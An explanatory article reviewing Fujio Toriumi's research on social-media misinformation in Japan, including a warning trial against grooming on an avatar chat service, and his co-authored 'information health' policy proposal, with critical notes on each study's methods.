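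The researchers could not read the tweets of nearly a million people, so they judged by hand whether the ten most influential users of each month were for or against using the drug. They then labelled anyone who retweeted supporters more often than opponents as a supporter, and anyone who did the reverse as an opponent. They repeated this step with the newly labelled users until they had labelled 69.7 per cent of the English users and 82.6 per cent of the Japanese. The paper describes 57 per cent of English users and 55 per cent of Japanese users as supporters, but these are shares of the labelled users. The shares of all users are about 40 and 46 per cent.

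Lai and colleagues then compared the links that supporters in both languages had shared, most of which led to pages in English. Japanese users usually posted an English link at about the same time as English users, but in many cases they posted it earlier, and it often spread quickly among them. Their Japanese summaries were mostly faithful to the originals. Lai and colleagues concluded that Japanese supporters were searching for English material themselves and not just picking up what was already popular. If so, an organisation that waits for a false claim to become popular in English before preparing a Japanese response may be too late.

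The timing is less certain than it looks, because the data contain only retweets that named the drug. If an English user posted a link first and nobody retweeted it, the link would seem to have appeared first in Japanese. The paper also shows the pattern as a curve but does not state what proportion of links Japanese users shared first.

In *A multilingual analysis of pro Russian misinformation on Twitter*, Lai, Toriumi and Yoshida (2024) extended the method to six languages to study the war in Ukraine. They gathered about 53 million tweets and retweets from 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, to 12 March. They looked for influential users who shared links to Russian outlets such as RT and Sputnik, and read their tweets to exclude satirists and people who were only showing what the other side said. They then labelled other users through their retweets, as before.

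| Language | Tweets and retweets | Users labelled pro-Russian | Share of labelled users |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.5 million | 220,000 | 6% |
| Japanese | 11.8 million | 40,000 | 5% |
| Spanish | 7.5 million | 177,000 | 20% |
| French | 1.7 million | 26,000 | 10% |
| Korean | 690,000 | 120 | under 1% |
| German | 571,000 | 7,000 | 7% |

The researchers took the most retweeted 1 per cent of the pro-Russian users' tweets, or at least 100 per language, and translated them into English by machine. A small language model turned each tweet into a list of 384 numbers, so that tweets on similar subjects had similar lists. The researchers used the lists to sort the tweets into about 60 clusters, then read them. They counted a cluster as misinformation only if they could point to a source that had debunked its claims.

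The five clusters that qualified concerned biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, Nazis in Ukraine, corruption by the Biden family, Ukrainian donations to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and the documentary *Ukraine on Fire*. On some days the stories about Nazis and about Clinton drew more retweets in Japanese than in English, although Lai and colleagues had labelled more than five times as many pro-Russian users in English. The researchers argue that this calls into question Japan's reputation for having little misinformation.

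It does show that a small group can be very active. But the most retweeted 1 per cent made up only about a third of pro-Russian retweets on average, and the Korean sample was just 100 tweets. The authors used only English sources to debunk the claims, and two of the five topics are about American politicians, so a falsehood that circulated only in Japanese had less chance of being counted.

### From anti-vaccine accounts to a political party

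Toriumi is the second author of the toilet-paper study and of both studies with Lai. Toriumi is the first author of *Anti-vaccine rabbit hole leads to political representation* (2024), written with Sakaki, Yoshida and Tetsuro Kobayashi, a political scientist at Waseda University, though the four state that they contributed equally. They wanted to know how people come to oppose vaccines, and whether this had helped Sanseito, a new party that combined opposition to vaccines with conspiracy theories, organic food and nationalist views of history. Sanseito won its first seat in the upper house in July 2022.

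Toriumi and his colleagues collected 98.8 million Japanese tweets from 2021 that mentioned vaccines. They linked pairs of tweets that many of the same people had retweeted, and found three large clusters: tweets supporting vaccines, criticising the government's vaccine policy, and opposing vaccines. About 197,000 accounts had posted or retweeted something from the anti-vaccine cluster.

A retweet does not always signal agreement, so the researchers judged people's attitudes by whom they followed. They drew 50,000 accounts at random from each cluster and calculated the share of anti-vaccine spreaders among the accounts each one followed. The top quarter, with a share of at least 12.3 per cent, became the "High" group, and the bottom quarter, with less than 0.24 per cent, became the "Low" group. The researchers could also reconstruct whom people followed in January 2020 by working out the order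 in which they had followed others.

The paper reports that the High group grew from 11.8 to 25 per cent in those two years. The second figure is 25 per cent by definition, because the group is the top quarter, and it covers 150,000 accounts, while the first covers only 115,335. Among the accounts with data for both dates, the High group still grew clearly, from 11.8 to 18.5 per cent. Of these accounts, 1,921 moved from Low to High, and none moved from High to Low.

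Toriumi and colleagues compared these 1,921 newcomers with the 12,999 accounts that had been in the High group all along. They grouped the accounts by who followed whom and labelled each cluster using the words in its users' profiles.

| Main interest of the cluster | Long-standing High accounts | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, spirituality and natural living | 37.8% | 82.7% |
| Left-wing parties and politicians | 31.3% | 10.0% |
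| Left-wing causes, such as opposition to nuclear power | 12.7% | 0.8% |
| Right-wing politics | 8.5% | 4.9% |

The newcomers showed little interest in established parties, but 13 per cent followed Sanseito or its leader in March 2022, and 24 per cent did by September, after the election. The long-standing group's interest in the party rose only slightly. Toriumi and his co-authors infer that health worries, spirituality and conspiracy theories led people to oppose vaccines, and that Sanseito then appealed to them. In the University of Tokyo's *Anti-vaccine conspiracies fuel divisive political discourse* (2024), Toriumi suggested that the long-standing group's left-wing leaning might stem from the Fukushima nuclear accident and the fear of contamination that followed.

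There may be a simpler reason. The study identified the anti-vaccine spreaders from their 2021 posts. Someone who followed many of them in January 2020, before Covid-19 vaccines existed, may have done so because of their politics. In that case, some of the "long-standing" opponents were left-wing users whose favourite accounts later turned against vaccines.

The study is even weaker evidence about the public as a whole. Anti-vaccine spreaders made up a third of the sample, although the pro-vaccine cluster had seven times as many accounts. The rise in Sanseito followers among the newcomers amounts to roughly 210 accounts, and people who follow a party do not necessarily vote for it. The study acknowledges this last point and proposes combining Twitter data with voter surveys. Toriumi told JST that Twitter data had become more expensive since Twitter turned into X, which could be a problem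 for this kind of research.

### A trial of warnings

Working with a company gives researchers another source of data and sometimes a chance to run an experiment. In *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users*, Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025) did this on Pigg Party, a CyberAgent service where people chat through cartoon avatars. About 65 per cent of its users are teenagers and 61 per cent are female. Adults who want to exploit children usually begin by winning their trust. This breaks no rule, so moderators often cannot act until late, although they can send a warning at any time.

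The researchers used a machine-learning model to find the users most at risk. The model used two weeks of data on who had contacted whom through chats, direct messages, comments, follows and likes, but not what they wrote. It estimated how likely each user was to break the rules against sexual grooming or to be the target of someone who did. The company had randomly split all users into two groups. Each day from 13 February to 30 June 2022, the system selected up to 200 high-risk users in each group and sent a message to those in one of them. In all, 12,842 people received at least one message, and 12,844 comparable people received none.

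The message told users that they were playing in a similar way to people who had run into trouble. It asked them not to share or request contact details, arrange to meet, or send pictures of themselves. Everyone got the same text because the researchers could not tell predators from victims, since a child who sends a photograph under pressure also breaks the rules.

Among women, the group that received messages had 21.6 per cent fewer violations in the first two weeks than the other group. The reduction was between 11 and 16 per cent for the next ten weeks, after which it was no longer statistically significant. Women who received the message were also less often the target of violations. This effect lasted about 12 weeks in avatar chat, with a gap in the second month, but only two weeks in direct messages. Takano and colleagues think this is because users can easily leave a chat room, while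 direct messages come from people they have already accepted as friends. Women in the message group also used the service slightly less at night, when most violations happen.

Men's behaviour did not change measurably on any of these measures. The researchers knew only the avatars' gender, but an earlier survey had found that it matched the user's in about nine out of ten cases. The most likely explanation is that the message made potential victims more careful but did not deter predators. It also failed to help boys at risk.

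Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the Twitter studies, although it covers only violations that moderators noticed. Repeating the message helped less. Women who received it twice broke the rules less often for four weeks, and a third message had no clear effect. People may have got used to it, or those who kept being selected may have been the hardest to influence. According to Takano, the paper won an encouragement prize from a Japanese telecommunications foundation.

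## Information health, policy advice and public statements on AI

Most of Toriumi's work on misinformation measures how false claims spread and their effects. In January 2022, he and Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a constitutional lawyer at Keio University, proposed "information health" (情報的健康) as a way to make people less vulnerable to such claims. The idea is that people should be able to take in a balanced range of information, much like a balanced diet.

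Toriumi and Yamamoto called the first version of their proposal, *Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech* (2022), preliminary and asked for comments. A second version, *健全な言論プラットフォームに向けて ver2.0*, followed in May 2023. Toriumi, Yamamoto and colleagues updated the proposal again in *Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech* (2024). By then it had 15 other authors, from fields including law, neuroscience, social psychology and journalism. A few worked for companies with a stake in the outcome, including the advertising agency Dentsu and the news app SmartNews.

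### Why a feed might be unhealthy

Toriumi and Yamamoto begin their argument with websites funded by advertising, which earn more when people open more pages. Commercially, a good article is therefore one that many people click on. They describe the result as an attention economy, in which information is plentiful and companies compete for the limited time people have to read it. They borrow psychology's distinction between System 1, or fast, automatic thinking, and System 2, or slow, deliberate thinking. Content that provokes a quick reaction earns clicks whether or not it is true. They argue that companies therefore have reason to appeal to System 1, even though democratic debate depends on System 2.

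In *情報化社会と情報的健康*, a set of slides from 2022, Toriumi explained two ways in which a person's view can narrow. An echo chamber, a group in which people mostly meet opinions like their own, forms because users prefer to follow those who agree with them. Soon everyone they can see holds the same opinion, and they conclude that they are in the majority and must be right. A filter bubble forms when a search engine or recommendation system selects what it predicts a person will want, and the person cannot tell what is missing. Toriumi and colleagues cite figures Facebook published in 2013, which showed that the average user could have seen about 1,500 posts a day but the algorithm showed around 300. Some selection is unavoidable at that volume, so the dispute is over who controls it and for what purpose.

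In slides on the first version, Toriumi and Yamamoto also propose a hypothesis about readers that they call "social porn", by analogy with expressions such as "inspiration porn". They suggest that people consume and share some stories to satisfy social needs, and care more about whether a story is interesting than whether it is important or even true. If they are right, a false story may keep much of its appeal after it is corrected.

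The comparison with food supplied a precedent for action. Japan passed a Basic Act on Food and Nutrition Education in 2005 in response to problems such as obesity and irregular meals. A separate law, the Food Labeling Act, requires labels to give the calories and nutritional value of food, so people can find out what they are eating while remaining free to eat what they like. Toriumi and his co-authors want something similar for news, with labels, regular check-ups and a "digital diet" for people who choose to change their habits. The diet would change the mix of information they consume, unlike a "digital detox", in which people disconnect altogether.

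In the first version, from 2022, information health meant a degree of "immunity" to fake news, or critical ability, which people would acquire from a balanced variety of information. For the second version, *健全な言論プラットフォームに向けてver2.0*, Toriumi and Yamamoto started from the World Health Organization's definition of health, which covers well-being as well as the absence of disease. Information health now means that people achieve the state of well-being they want in their information environment. Yamamoto described this definition as more inclusive in *「健全な言論プラットフォームに向けてver2.0」の公表（5月29日）について*. It is also harder to measure. Someone who is content with a one-sided feed seems to be healthy under the new definition but unhealthy under the old one. Toriumi and Yamamoto still recommend variety as a source of immunity, so the 2024 text contains both ideas.

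### What the proposal asks for

Most of the demands apply to the largest platforms, although the authors do not specify exactly which companies these are. They want platforms to show users how personalised their feed is, let them reduce the personalisation, and offer some items the system has not chosen for them. Platforms should also publish the factors that determine what users see, and take outside advice on ethics and on what they remove. Before deleting posts or restricting accounts, platforms should try milder measures such as warnings.

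The paper suggests that platforms could place fact-checks beside disputed posts or show them only to people who have seen the false claim. The second option fits the toilet-paper study better, since that study's simulation supports keeping corrections away from people who had never encountered the rumour.

In some situations platforms would switch to a different way of ranking content:

| Situation | What the platform would do |
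|---|---|
| Elections and referendums | Present parties and candidates fairly, favour reliable media and restrict targeted political advertising |
| Disasters | Put evacuation orders and information from public bodies and news organisations first |
| Pandemics | Deliver accurate information quickly, including what people need to decide about vaccination |
| Use by minors | Apply settings suited to the user's age, which the child or a guardian could adjust |
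| War | Help users avoid spreading propaganda, and give people in war zones reliable safety information |

The authors ask less of users, who should learn how the attention economy works and monitor their own information diet. News organisations should explain how they choose stories and take care not to amplify rumours by reporting on what is trending. Advertisers should pay for quality, not just page views. To help advertisers, the authors support Originator Profile, which would attach verified information about the publisher to a web page. They also question "zero-rating", in which a mobile operator exempts certain services from a customer's data limit, because it gives people a financial reason to stay with those services.

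The authors base their advice for government on Japan's constitution. Article 21 protects freedom of expression, and the Supreme Court held in 1989 that people need opportunities to receive a variety of information. Article 13 protects the pursuit of happiness, which the authors take to include the freedom to read selectively. They conclude that the state should help make varied information available but must not make anyone consume it. The state could promote education, require platforms to be open about how they work, and make sure news publishers can bargain with platforms on fair terms. The authors say it should not decide what information health is, warning that this could lead to "information health fascism".

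### Labels, check-ups and a wider choice of news

The laboratory's brochure briefly describes three tools that Toriumi's group has worked on based on these ideas. The first is an "information calorie" label, meant to express facts about a news item as numbers. The group uses clustering, machine learning and network analysis to extract the item's sources, other opinions on the subject and related information. The joint proposal adds other possible ingredients, such as who published the item, for what purpose, and whether a person or an AI wrote it. It also lists the choice of "nutritional elements" as an unsolved problem. One-sidedness, for example, has no agreed unit of measurement, unlike calories or salt.

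The check-up is called the *jōhō dokku* (情報ドック), after the *ningen dokku*, a comprehensive medical examination common in Japan. It uses social media data and records of the articles a person has read to show how much contact they have had with conspiracy theories and how closed their circle is. It also includes a questionnaire-like check of information habits. The joint proposal suggests comparing what a user sees with what is on social media as a whole. If 30 per cent of all posts about a policy were critical of it, but 90 per cent of those in one person's feed were, the gap of 60 percentage points would show that the feed is unusual. It would not show whether the critical posts are accurate, so a check-up would need a separate measure of reliability, which the proposal also recommends.

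Some of their other ideas are more playful. A user could try a simulated feed containing only Covid-19 conspiracy theories, or only sweets, to experience an extreme information diet. An avatar could gain weight when its owner read only sensational stories.

The brochure reports an effect on behaviour for only one of the three tools, the recommender. When someone reads an article, the system suggests a related one outside that person's usual interests. A reader of entertainment news might get a story that connects entertainment with politics, business or sport. The group found that people read a wider variety of articles and clicked on recommendations more often, though the brochure gives no figures. The increase in clicks matters because platforms would be more willing to adopt a system that did not reduce their traffic. But people who read about more subjects do not necessarily encounter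 more opinions. A fan of a singer could read about the singer's business dealings and political friends without meeting a view they disagreed with.

Toriumi is also taking part in a larger project, "Supporting Information Choice Behavior for Digital Well-Being", which Yutaka Arakawa of Kyushu University leads. The National Institute of Informatics lists it as running from fiscal 2023 to 2027. The keywords for projects Toriumi takes part in include information health, filter bubbles and people's information preferences.

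### Objections

Any label or score requires somebody to decide what counts as healthy. Toriumi and his co-authors see a danger in this, because totalitarian governments, including Nazi Germany, have misused the idea of health. They propose leaving the decision to individuals. Check-ups would be voluntary, the government could not act as a practitioner of digital diets, and practitioners might need a certificate, as health advisers do. They also warn that someone could use phrases such as "think for yourself" to draw people into something worse.

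This answers the objection fairly well for tools that people choose to use, but less convincingly for the special modes, which would change everyone's feed. During an election, for instance, a platform would have to decide which media were reliable enough to favour, and a party that distrusted those media could reasonably object. Publishing the criteria would help people challenge the decision, but the platform would still be making it.

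Critics also doubt that echo chambers and filter bubbles do as much harm as people fear. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business lobby, commented on the issue in June 2023 to a government working group on defamation and other harmful content. It said evidence presented by others to another official study group had shown the effects of echo chambers and filter bubbles to be limited so far, and that new regulation needed a firmer factual basis. Although the association represents companies that regulation might affect, its conclusion is close to that of Toriumi and Yamamoto, who oppose strict legal controls on platforms at this stage because such controls could hold back innovation and lead to censorship.

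The joint proposal is inconsistent on this question. A footnote calls for careful empirical research and cites Tatsuo Tanaka and Satoshi Hamaya's book *The Internet Does Not Divide Society*. The main text makes a stronger claim, presenting the attacks on the United States Capitol in 2021 and on government buildings in Brazil in 2023 as examples of what echo chambers can do. Toriumi's own Twitter studies do not settle the question. In the 2017 election data, the two largest parties had mostly separate retweeters, but people may read much that they never retweet.

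A 2022 book on online division, published by Keiso Shobo, gives a different explanation. Its preface mainly blames the unlimited power that the internet gives individuals to broadcast to others. On this account, hostile camps already encounter each other constantly and exchange abuse. A more varied feed might then do little good, or even add to the quarrelling. Both explanations could be true, each of different people, but they call for different remedies.

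Little is known about whether labels and check-ups would change people's habits. The researchers say they have yet to work out how to present such information effectively. Their surveys suggest some obstacles. In November 2022, 73 per cent of 2,197 respondents had never heard of echo chambers, and 69 per cent had never heard of filter bubbles. About 63 per cent agreed with "healthy information consumption", but the questionnaire defined this as following one's interests while being aware of such problems, so a person could agree without wanting to read anything different. The respondents, recruited online, were fairly young, with only 4 per cent aged 60 or over.

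In March 2024 Teppei Koguchi of Shizuoka University, one of the co-authors, asked people to rate their information habits against those of the people around them, on a scale where 50 was average. The mean was 56.4 in Japan and between 60.9 and 65.5 in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. People who think their habits are already better than average have little reason to take a check-up. The co-authors recognise that those who most need one may be the least interested, and propose incentives. Koguchi also found that people would pay only about 100 to 200 yen a month for a hypothetical app that eliminated filter bubbles and fake news.

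The closest experimental evidence from Toriumi's group is a trial on Pigg Party, in which warning messages changed women's behaviour for some weeks but had no measurable effect on men. Reading the news is a very different activity, but the result is a reason to test labels over several months and to analyse groups separately.

### Advice to government and work with the press

Information health has reached policymakers, often through Yamamoto. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees broadcasting and telecommunications, has published Toriumi and Yamamoto's slides on both versions. Yamamoto also presented the idea to the ministry's expert panel on the soundness of information in digital space. He argued that dealing with falsehoods one by one is like playing whack-a-mole unless the attention economy changes. For example, he linked the false posts that followed the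 Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024 to X's practice of sharing advertising revenue with its users. Twitter had no such scheme when Toriumi studied the rumours of 2011.

Toriumi supplied slides to a ministry, but these documents do not establish that he sat on any of its panels. The biography in Open Access Government gives no dates or duties for his board seat at the Japan Institute of Law and Information Systems.

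The laboratory's brochure lists press and television coverage of its research. TV Tokyo's business news programme featured it in April 2018. The *Nikkei* newspaper, the Kyodo news agency and NHK's evening news covered it in April and May 2020, and the *Mainichi* newspaper did so twice in early 2022. Toriumi also contributed to *僕らのAI論* (2019), a popular book about AI and the mind, and wrote an article on the nature of false rumours on social media for the magazine *NII Today* in September 2020. He presented the second version of the joint proposal and the work to put it into practice in a 2023 keynote lecture, *情報的健康の実装に向けて*.

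### Views on AI

The first version of the proposal appeared before ChatGPT and did not deal with generative AI. The 2024 version warns that readers often cannot tell where AI-generated text comes from, and that other systems may reuse it before anyone has checked it. It compares such text to "delicious poison apples", which do harm without people noticing. It also warns of an "information tsunami", in which someone floods the internet with realistic falsehoods to influence public opinion. It therefore calls for labels showing whether a person or an AI produced an item, and for news organisations to disclose whether they use generative AI.

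The authors were also sceptical of chatbots. They wrote that systems like ChatGPT had only a superficial understanding of what users meant, that people filled in the gaps themselves, and that the conversational format could make users dependent. The criticism about understanding applied to the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 but no longer applies to newer models. Dependence could become a more serious concern as models improve.

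Toriumi shares these opinions with 16 co-authors, and his research on rumours did not test them. Some of the bolder predictions in the appendices are individual contributors' own. Shinichi Yamaguchi of the International University of Japan, for example, expected that AI would soon generate more information than people do.

Keio University's X Dignity Center continued work on the subject in January 2026 with *AI時代の報道機関のあり方に関する提言*, a set of proposals for news organisations. It argues that they need policies on their own use of AI and should also monitor AI systems. The proposals are the center's and are not evidence of Toriumi's views. News searches found no statement by Toriumi from 2025 or 2026 on AI-generated falsehoods, elections, regulation, the use of chatbots to check facts, or the risks of advanced AI, such as people losing control of it. He may have discussed these subjects elsewhere.
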